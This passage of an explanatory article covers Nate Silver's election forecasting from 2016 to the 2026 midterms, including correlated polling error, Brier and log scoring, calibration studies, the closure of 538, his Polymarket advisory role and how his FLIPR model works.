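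A model would not have prevented every error. FiveThirtyEight did model individual primaries, and it gave Hillary Clinton a more than 99% chance of winning the Michigan primary, but Bernie Sanders won.

### The 2016 forecast

For the general election, Silver published a forecast based only on polls, another that added fundamentals, and a "now-cast" that estimated the result if the election were held that day. In July, between the two party conventions, the now-cast gave Trump a 53.8% chance of winning. Gawker's *Don't Listen to Nate Silver, Listen to Me* complained that polls taken at that moment were known to be meaningless and that publishing the number could only cause panic. Readers took the now-cast for a prediction, the same weakness Silver had mocked in Wang's snapshot.

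His final forecast gave Clinton about a 71% chance of winning and Trump 29%. The New York Times gave Clinton 85%, HuffPost 98% and Wang 99%. Three days before the vote, HuffPost's Ryan Grim accused Silver of shifting the polls toward Trump to fit his own opinion of the race. They were arguing over FiveThirtyEight's trend adjustment, which updated older state polls to reflect later movement in other polls. Silver replied furiously that he used the adjustment because it had worked best in past elections.

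Silver had forecast that Clinton would win the national vote by 3.6 points, and she won it by 2.1. Trump won the Electoral College by taking Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, each by less than one point.

### Correlated polling error

The forecasters had mostly the same polls but differed mainly in how they allowed for correlated polling error, a miss in the same direction in many states at once. Suppose a candidate leads in three states and has a 20% chance of losing each. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If the errors move together completely, the candidate loses either all three or none, so the chance of losing all three is 20%. Actual elections fall between these extremes. If the errors are normally distributed and half of their variance is shared, the chance is about 5%.

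The example is close to FiveThirtyEight's actual forecast, which gave Trump about a 23% chance of winning Pennsylvania, 21% in Michigan and 16% in Wisconsin. Multiplied together, these also come to 0.8%.

Polling errors are linked because polling firms make the same mistakes in similar places. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) describe one such mistake from 2016 in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*. Pollsters in some Midwestern states surveyed too many highly educated voters and did not correct for it, which inflated Clinton's support. Taking more polls of the same kind doesn't reduce this kind of error. In Silver Bulletin, the newsletter he started after leaving ABC, Silver still uses 2016 as his example of a party beating its polls across the board. He argues that a forecaster who treats each race separately will miss that possibility.

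Wang had allowed for shared error, but he had again made it too small. After the election he wrote that his figure had been too low by a factor of five, and that this explained why his 99% was higher than other forecasts. With a two-point lead and a normally distributed error, a candidate wins 99% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.8 points and 69% of the time if it is 4. Wang had promised to eat a bug if Trump won more than 240 electoral votes, and he ate a cricket on CNN.

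### Was 29% a good forecast?

Silver told WNYC Studios' *Can We Trust the Polls?* that "our forecast did a great job in 2016," because very few people had given Trump a 30% chance of winning, and 30% is "kind of a lot." He compared it to the chance that a good baseball player gets a hit.

Scores computed from the final national probabilities give the same ranking as he does. The table also includes the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. It penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. Lower is better for both scores.

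| Forecaster, 2016 | Clinton's chance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| New York Times | 85% | 0.72 | 1.90 |
| HuffPost | 98% | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

But a forecast that gave each candidate a 50% chance would have scored 0.25 and 0.69, better than all of them. Because Trump won, the forecasts that gave him the best chance rank highest. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) explains that FiveThirtyEight's figure, which the paper rounds to 72%, was the share of simulations that Clinton won. That share describes the real election only if the simulations resemble it, and even a calibrated forecaster's 72% predictions are wrong 28% of the time.

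The state results provide a little more evidence about how accurate the forecasts were. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) checked Silver's ranges for the 16 most competitive states and found the result inside them in 15, about what one would expect of 95% ranges. However, it estimated the width of the ranges by eye. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) compared several models over the campaign. FiveThirtyEight's version with fundamentals had the best overall Brier score, but the paper's own model came first when states were weighted by their electoral votes.

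Testing calibration properly requires many forecasts. In 2019, FiveThirtyEight's Jay Boice and Gus Wezerek published a test of the site's politics and sports forecasts. Events given a 70% chance had happened 71% of the time, and events given a 5% chance had happened 4% of the time. That is excellent calibration, but Gelman and colleagues point out that the study's hundreds of thousands of election predictions included a new prediction for each race every day. There were far fewer separate races, and they came from only a few election years. Even with ten independent events at 70%, the standard error is 14 percentage points, so a success rate between 50% and 90% would be consistent with good calibration.

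When outsiders found a fault in FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, it was too much caution. *Irrational Exuberance* (2019) examined its forecasts for 506 House, Senate and governor races in 2018. Underdogs given a 10% to 20% chance won only about a sixth as often as forecast. For the version that combined polls and fundamentals, the paper's correction raised favorites' chances from 80% to 89% and from 90% to 97%. Silver had noticed the same pattern in his own review. But all these races took place on one day, in a year without a large surprise. A forecaster who allows for a large error shared across races will look too cautious in most such years.

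Sports are a better test because the games are many and nearly independent. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, studied forecasts of National Hockey League games in the 2020–21 season. Home teams won 53% of the games, so a forecaster who said 53% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. Guthrie and Franck therefore also measured boldness, meaning how widely the forecasts spread. They transformed each forecast x into

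δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ),

which leaves it unchanged when δ and γ are both 1. With δ = 1 and γ = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. FiveThirtyEight's hockey forecasts were well calibrated as they stood, but ran only from 26% to 78%. By accepting a 95% probability of good calibration instead of 99%, Guthrie and Franck could stretch them to a range of 10% to 91%.

How much of this carries over to presidential elections is doubtful. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, show why counting states helps so little. If a forecaster covers N states in each of T elections, and the successes and failures within an election have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is

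σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single state. More states shrink only the first term. With 50 states, one election and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.314σ², so the 50 results carry about as much information as three independent ones.

The sports results and the 2019 study make it likely that Silver and his staff understood how to turn errors into well-calibrated probabilities, but they can't show that Trump's chance was 29% rather than 15% or 40%. The better argument for 29% is that Silver had allowed beforehand for the kind of error that occurred.

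### The 2020 forecast

In 2020 FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden an 89% chance of winning the presidency, and he won. Trump won three places where the forecast favored Biden: Florida, North Carolina and Maine's second congressional district, which awards its own elector.

The 2020 forecast of the vote was less accurate than the one in 2016. Silver expected Biden to win nationally by 8 points, and he won by 4.5. The miss was 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 in 2016. In Wisconsin, Biden led the polls by about 8 points and won by 0.6. The American Association for Public Opinion Research later called the error in the national polls the largest in 40 years. Yet FiveThirtyEight's Brier score for predicting the winner improved from 0.51 in 2016 to 0.01, because Biden's lead was large enough to survive the miss. A score from one election is therefore weak evidence of a model's quality.

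Before the vote, Gelman and colleagues had criticized how the 2020 model linked the states. In September, its 95% range for Biden's share of the vote in Florida ran from 42% to 60%, which they found implausibly wide for a swing state. The model also implied that if Trump won California, he would still have a 30% chance of losing the election, although a Republican who carries California has almost certainly won in a landslide. They inferred that the correlations between states were too low, and that Silver had compensated by making each state's range too wide.

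Gelman and one of his coauthors, G. Elliott Morris, had built the rival forecast at The Economist, so they were not neutral, but the California figure is hard to defend. According to Grimmer and colleagues, The Economist overestimated Biden's share of the two-party vote by 2.1 points, compared with 1.75 for FiveThirtyEight. The average of ten forecasts based on fundamentals, a method Silver had long criticized, missed by 0.1 points. Poll-based forecasts had been more accurate than fundamentals-based ones in 2008 and 2012.

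FiveThirtyEight had now picked the winner in three of four presidential elections. Grimmer and colleagues calculated that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone guessing at random. Distinguishing a perfectly calibrated 89% forecaster from one who always says 85% would take 2,588 years. These calculations use only final results, and one can still reject a model for bad reasoning, as Gelman and colleagues did with California. But they weaken any claim, by Silver or anyone else, that a few presidential elections prove a forecaster's skill.

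### ABC News and the closure

Disney moved FiveThirtyEight from ESPN to ABC News, another of its divisions, in 2018. The 2022 midterms were the last national election the site covered under Silver. Its final forecast gave Republicans a 59% chance of taking the Senate, which Democrats kept.

In April 2023, Disney laid off much of FiveThirtyEight's staff as part of a large round of layoffs. Silver announced that his contract would not be extended, and he left in May. ABC kept the name, website and archive, while Silver kept the election models. He writes in Silver Bulletin that his deal with Disney left him the rights to every model he had designed for the site, and that some code from his 2010 midterm forecast is still in use.

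ABC therefore still owned the site but no longer had the forecasts that had made it famous. It hired Morris to build a new model, which Silver attacked in 2024, and shortened the site's name to 538. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored the national forecasts for the last month of the 2024 campaign. 538 had an average Brier score of 0.252 and Silver's model 0.241, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The difference is too small to show that ABC's model was worse.

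On March 5, 2025, ABC closed 538 and laid off the remaining staff. Silver wrote in his newsletter that Disney had been generous and had almost never interfered with the journalism, but was never very interested in running the site as a business. He thought the site had talented writers and editors but too few people to develop products and plan for growth. His complaint resembles the one he had about the New York Times, that the owner would not invest in building up the site. Silver had run the newsroom for nine of those years, so he was also judging a company he had helped to shape. In May 2026 ABC took down the archive of several thousand articles and redirected its addresses to the ABC politics page, leaving only the site's data pages online.

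## The Silver Bulletin, On the Edge and Polymarket, 2023 to 2026

After he left ABC News, Silver made his newsletter, Silver Bulletin, his main business. He publishes it on Substack, a platform where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. Anyone can see his polling averages, but the forecasts are for paying subscribers. *FLIPR 2026 midterm election forecast* (Silver and McKown-Dawson, 2026), for example, shows the polls of the main races but has the odds behind a paywall. While an election model is running, Silver usually charges new monthly subscribers more, as he explained in *What Trump's latest slump means for the midterms*. Existing subscribers keep their old price, and the annual price doesn't change.

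The newsletter grew 35%, from 282,000 subscribers in November 2024 to 382,000 in November 2026. Substack's totals include people who read for free, so they don't show how much money Silver makes. His costs must be far lower than FiveThirtyEight's, because the staff is tiny. Eli McKown-Dawson gathers much of the data, updates Trump's approval rating up to three times a day and writes many of the articles with Silver. Forecasts for soccer and American football help fill the time between elections.

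In September 2026 Silver also started a weekly podcast, *Still Counting*, with Clare Malone and Galen Druke, two former FiveThirtyEight colleagues. Crooked Media lists elections, betting markets and AI among the show's subjects. Former aides to Barack Obama founded Crooked Media, so the partnership may revive the old complaint that Silver favors Democrats.

### The 2024 forecast

Silver published his first 2024 presidential forecast on June 26, the day before Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump, and gave Trump about a 66% chance of winning. Biden withdrew in July and Kamala Harris replaced him. By early September Trump was above 60% again, although Harris led the national polls. This was partly because Silver's model subtracts points from a candidate's polls after the party convention, to allow for the brief rise that usually follows. Harris's polls had hardly risen, so the subtraction made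 her look weak.

The final forecast was almost an exact tie. Harris won 40,012 of 80,000 simulations and Trump won 39,718. The other 270 ended in a 269–269 Electoral College tie, which the House of Representatives would probably have settled in Trump's favor. Even if each candidate had exactly a 50% chance, the number of Harris wins would typically vary by about 141 between runs of the program, so her lead was too small to be meaningful.

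Silver's odds were tied, but a lopsided electoral count was still plausible, and his most likely single map had Trump winning all seven swing states. If those states had been independent coin tosses, each possible map would have had a 1 in 128 chance. Because polling errors are correlated, a sweep by either candidate was much more likely. Trump did sweep them and won 312 electoral votes. He also won the national vote by 1.5 points, although Silver's final polling average had Harris ahead by one (quoted in Forster 2026, *Nate Silver Reveals ‘Insane’ Pattern in Final Election Forecasts*).

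The forecast was too close to 50% to count as picking a winner. It was more useful as a warning that a small polling error could produce a lopsided electoral map.

Silver also suspected that too many polls showed a close race. Of 249 late swing-state polls he checked, 193 had the candidates within 2.5 points of each other, while sampling error alone should have put only about 55% that close. He put the odds against this by chance at 9.5 trillion to one and blamed herding, in which pollsters adjust or withhold results that look out of line. The calculation rules out pure random sampling but doesn't prove that anyone withheld a poll. Many firms now weight their samples by how people say they voted last time, which also pulls results together.

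### The quarrel with G. Elliott Morris

In July 2024, the 538 forecast, which Morris had taken over, showed a nearly even race, with Biden slightly ahead at times, while Silver's model made Trump a clear favorite. Silver argued that 538's forecast was barely responding to the polls after Biden's disastrous debate, and that its results didn't always make sense. He complained that in Wisconsin the combined forecast was better for Biden than either the polls or the fundamentals that went into it.

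A model that estimates all the states together can put Biden up by 3 in a state where the polls have Trump up by 2 and the fundamentals have Biden up by 2, because information from other states also moves the estimate. But the result looks like an arithmetic mistake, since no weighted average of the two could produce it, and it calls for an explanation.

Morris replied that summer polls are a poor guide to November, and that economic growth and incumbency deserved a lot of weight with four months to go. Silver's own 2012 model had done much the same early in the campaign, so the two disagreed about how much weight fundamentals should get and for how long. Biden then withdrew, so nobody could test either forecast of a Biden–Trump race. 538 suspended its model and released a revised one for Harris in late August. On Election Day, it also gave each candidate about a 50% chance of winning.

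### On the Edge

Silver's second major book, *On the Edge*, came out in August 2024. It describes two American elites. "The River" is his name for people who take calculated risks for a living or think as if they did: poker players, sports bettors, venture capitalists, hedge-fund managers and cryptocurrency traders. "The Village" is the established world of the media, universities and government, which he finds more cautious, more conformist and mostly Democratic. Silver counts himself among the Riverians, who think in terms of expected value and like to separate a question from its political context.

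Silver drew on about 200 interviews and his own gambling for *On the Edge*. While writing it, he bet about $1.8 million on professional basketball over one season and finished roughly $5,000 ahead, a return of 0.3%. Bookmakers also limited how much he could bet. His results suggest that even a skilled forecaster will find it hard to make money against a good market.

The book's main cautionary example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. Silver interviewed him several times. Bankman-Fried had said he would keep accepting a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten bets the average outcome is 1.22 times the starting value, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, about 1 in 840. Professional gamblers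 limit the risk of ruin with the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to stake. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of 2%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic who fits Silver's description of a Riverian, wrote a very long, mostly favorable review of the book. Less friendly reviewers found it long and its two camps too loosely defined. They have a point about the definitions. A poker professional risks his own money against equals, while a venture capitalist mostly risks other people's and can survive nine failures out of ten. Putting both in the River helps Silver explain how they think alike, but it obscures the difference in who loses money when a bet fails.

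The closing chapters cover effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and the risk that AI will destroy humanity or permanently damage its prospects. Silver likes effective altruists' willingness to put numbers on hard questions but doubts that one can add up everything that matters in a single unit. He listens both to people who think an AI catastrophe is nearly certain and to those who dismiss it, and has put his own probability at 5% to 10%. In a later interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies*, he said he expected superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, to keep outperforming AI.

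### Polymarket

On July 16, 2024, a month before the book appeared, the prediction market Polymarket announced it had hired Silver as an adviser. According to Axios' *Nate Silver joins prediction market startup as more people bet on news* (2024), the company wanted to build more forecasts around news events, and Silver would keep writing his newsletter. Users had traded more than $400 million on the site that year. Polymarket did not yet accept trades from Americans or charge fees, though it expected to introduce fees eventually.

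Someone who trusts a 70% forecast from Silver can pay 60 cents on Polymarket for a contract worth $1 if the event happens, and expect to make 10 cents. Silver has a conflict of interest because his forecasts can move prices on an exchange that pays him. Public interest in election odds also benefits both Polymarket and the Silver Bulletin.

In September 2024, when Silver's model favored Trump, some of Harris's supporters made the cruder accusation that Peter Thiel, whose venture fund had invested in Polymarket, was in effect paying for the forecast. Silver answered that he advised Polymarket and did not work for Thiel, and that his model was largely the one he had used in 2020. He has also disclosed his advisory role in newsletter posts that discuss the company. The accusation is weak, since a convention adjustment that Silver had used in earlier elections explains much of Trump's rise in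 the forecast, and the final forecast was a tie. But disclosure doesn't remove the milder conflict of interest, because readers can't tell how the job affects which markets he writes about or how favorably he covers them.

Fortune (2026) quoted Silver as saying that prediction markets are "cool" but that people should "stop treating them as magic." He didn't think they were a good substitute for polls or belonged in models. In June 2026, Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had given the reality-television personality Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of reaching the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, but he finished third. It is not clear whether Silver still held the advisory role by the midterms. Forster's Election Day article about Silver's comparison of his own forecasts with Polymarket's does not mention it.

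### How FLIPR works

Silver launched his 2026 model for House, Senate and governor races in August and named it FLIPR, for Forecast with Leading Indicators, Polls and (Expert) Ratings. It has three versions. Lite uses polls as far as possible, Classic adds fundamentals, and Deluxe, the default, adds ratings from three groups of election experts.

Like his earlier models, FLIPR starts with polling averages. It then adjusts polls of registered voters to estimate what they would have shown among likely voters, using surveys that publish both results. In August, Silver said that Democrats were doing about two and a half points better among likely voters in those surveys, so a 3-point Democratic lead in a poll of registered voters would count as a lead of up to 5.5. Earlier versions assumed that this adjustment usually helps Republicans. Silver dropped the assumption because college-educated voters,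 who turn out reliably, have moved toward the Democrats.

The adjustment raised the Democrats' lead on the generic ballot, a poll question about which party people would support for Congress, from about 6.5 points to about 8. FLIPR combines that figure with a second estimate of the national mood, which comes from comparing many polls of individual races with how each place usually leans. For example, Texas votes about 11 points more Republican than the country, so a two-point Democratic lead there is 13 points better for the party than the state's usual lean.

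Many House districts have few polls or none. For these, Silver uses a system called CANTOR, which compares all 435 districts and 50 states by past voting, population and geography, much as PECOTA compared baseball players. Suppose a district's usual lean and the national mood together suggest a Democratic lead of 2 points. Democrats are polling 4 points better than expected in one similar district and 1 point worse in another. If similarity gives these districts weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the correction is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2 points, and the estimated lead becomes 4. The real calculation is more complicated, partly because pollsters tend to choose districts where they expect a close race. Silver Bulletin describes CANTOR as generally less accurate than either local polls or fundamentals, so Classic gives it only a modest weight.

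The fundamentals include incumbency, individual donations, experience in office and scandals. Silver gives donations from a candidate's home state five times the weight of others. For congressional races, almost half the weight within the fundamentals now often goes to a simpler calculation that uses only the generic ballot and the area's past voting. Voters split their tickets less than they used to, so the qualities of individual candidates matter less. FLIPR also relies more on fundamentals for Congress than the 2022 model did. This is a change for Silver, who argued in 2012 against political scientists' faith in fundamentals, though those arguments were about presidential elections, which offer far fewer past cases.

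The experts' ratings get the least weight. Silver found that experts tend to assume a politically neutral year until late in the campaign, so FLIPR first shifts all their ratings to match its own estimate of the national mood. In early August, that meant moving them about 5 points toward the Democrats. If Classic has a Democrat ahead by 3 points and the adjusted ratings imply a lead of 6, giving the ratings a one-sixth weight raises the forecast lead to 3.5. Across about 500 races, Deluxe typically picks only one or two more winners than Classic.

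The program then simulates all the elections together 40,000 times. Each simulation draws a national error that affects every race, errors for groups such as Hispanic voters or Catholics, and separate errors for each state and each race. A candidate with a 3-point lead wins 88% of the time if the margin of error is 5 points and 72% of the time if it is 10. Running so many simulations limits the random variation in a figure such as 82% to about 0.2 points, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the polls.

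Silver used AI coding tools to check every line of the 2022 program and improve many of them. Writing the code for Alaska's and Maine's ranked-choice elections took a couple of hours, and he thought it would once have taken a couple of days. During the review, he also found that the experts' assumption of a neutral year had been unintentionally influencing the Deluxe forecast. Silver sees the tools as an aid to judgment and thinks they are probably better at reviewing an existing model than at building a new one.

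Just before the launch, FLIPR's data file mistakenly gave candidates with no experience a 9, on a scale that runs from 0 for someone who has never won an election to 3 for a senator or governor. The program therefore rated them above any senator or governor and forecast that they would beat incumbents by wide margins. Silver noticed because the forecasts looked absurd. A smaller error of the same kind would be much harder to spot in a model with 68 input files and 14,000 lines of code, and readers can't look for one because he still keeps the program private.

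### The 2026 midterms

Republicans went into the election with a 53–47 majority in the Senate. On August 24, FLIPR gave Democrats a 56.8% chance of taking it, according to Newsweek's *Nate Silver Outlines Which Races Could Decide Control of Senate* (2026). Democrats won both chambers on Election Day, November 3, when the forecast gave them an 82% chance of winning the Senate and a 96% chance of winning the House.

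The Brier scores are 0.04² = 0.0016 for the House and 0.18² = 0.0324 for the Senate. Forster gives the final Senate chance as 80%, which would make the Senate score 0.04. In *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, Morris (2026) compared these forecasts with others, including one from FiftyPlusOne, the company he founded after 538 closed.

| Forecaster, 2026 | Chance of Democratic House | Brier score | Chance of Democratic Senate | Brier score |
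|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

As in 2016, the forecaster who gave the winning side the highest chance automatically comes first. If the true chance of a Democratic Senate was 82%, a forecaster who said exactly that would score 0.0324 when Democrats won and 0.6724 when they lost, or 0.148 on average. Silver's score is therefore low partly because the more likely result happened. The two chambers also aren't separate tests, because the same national swing decided both.

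Morris's ranking on November 5 covered more than control of Congress, combining six measures of accuracy for eight forecasters and the prediction markets. It put Silver Bulletin first overall and FiftyPlusOne second. Morris was grading his own work and had quarreled with Silver for years, so his ranking is easier to believe than if he had placed Silver lower.

A day later, Morris (2026) reported a different ranking in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*. The Times had compared forecasts of individual races over the whole campaign and found FiftyPlusOne the most accurate at almost every stage. The two results are compatible, since the best forecaster at the end may not have been the best in August. The earlier forecasts matter more to someone deciding in September where to donate or campaign.

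The Times also compared the models with the markets and found, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), that the markets did no better for most of the race but did better close to Election Day, as the polls became stale. Traders can react to news that isn't in the polls. On Election Day, Polymarket gave Nevada's Republican governor an 81% chance of losing while FLIPR had the race near 50%, and Silver suggested that the traders were already using early-voting data.

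Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, claimed a victory for ordinary people over "the elites" and pointed out that market favorites had won 479 of the first 487 races. Most of those races were never in doubt, as was true of the 50 states Silver called in 2012. Silver replied on X, "Give me a break" (Boniello, 2026, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*). He wrote that the polls and models had guided traders, and that the better models had been more confident than the markets and "got there more quickly."

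The final figures only narrowly support Silver on confidence. He had written on Election Day that the markets and FLIPR were in "pretty insane agreement," with an average difference of 3 points per state in the Senate races. The published evidence on speed is mostly about Morris's model, which on every day from August 1 gave Democrats a better chance of winning the Senate than either market did. Silver was also criticizing the main competitor of Polymarket, which had hired him, although his criticism applied equally to Polymarket.

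Democrats won by more than most forecasters expected. By November 22 they had 258 House seats, their largest majority since the 1992 election (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). Republicans had at least 173, with four races undecided (Curran, *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*, 2026). The day after the vote, Morris expected Democrats to have at least 55 Senate seats, two more than his model's middle forecast (*Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate*, 2026).

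Before the election, Silver wrote that he might put some chips on Democrats doing slightly worse than their polls but still taking the Senate, some on Republicans narrowly holding it, and a few on a Democratic blowout. Democrats won in a blowout, so his model's 82% forecast proved a better guide than his hunch that they would fall slightly short of their polls.
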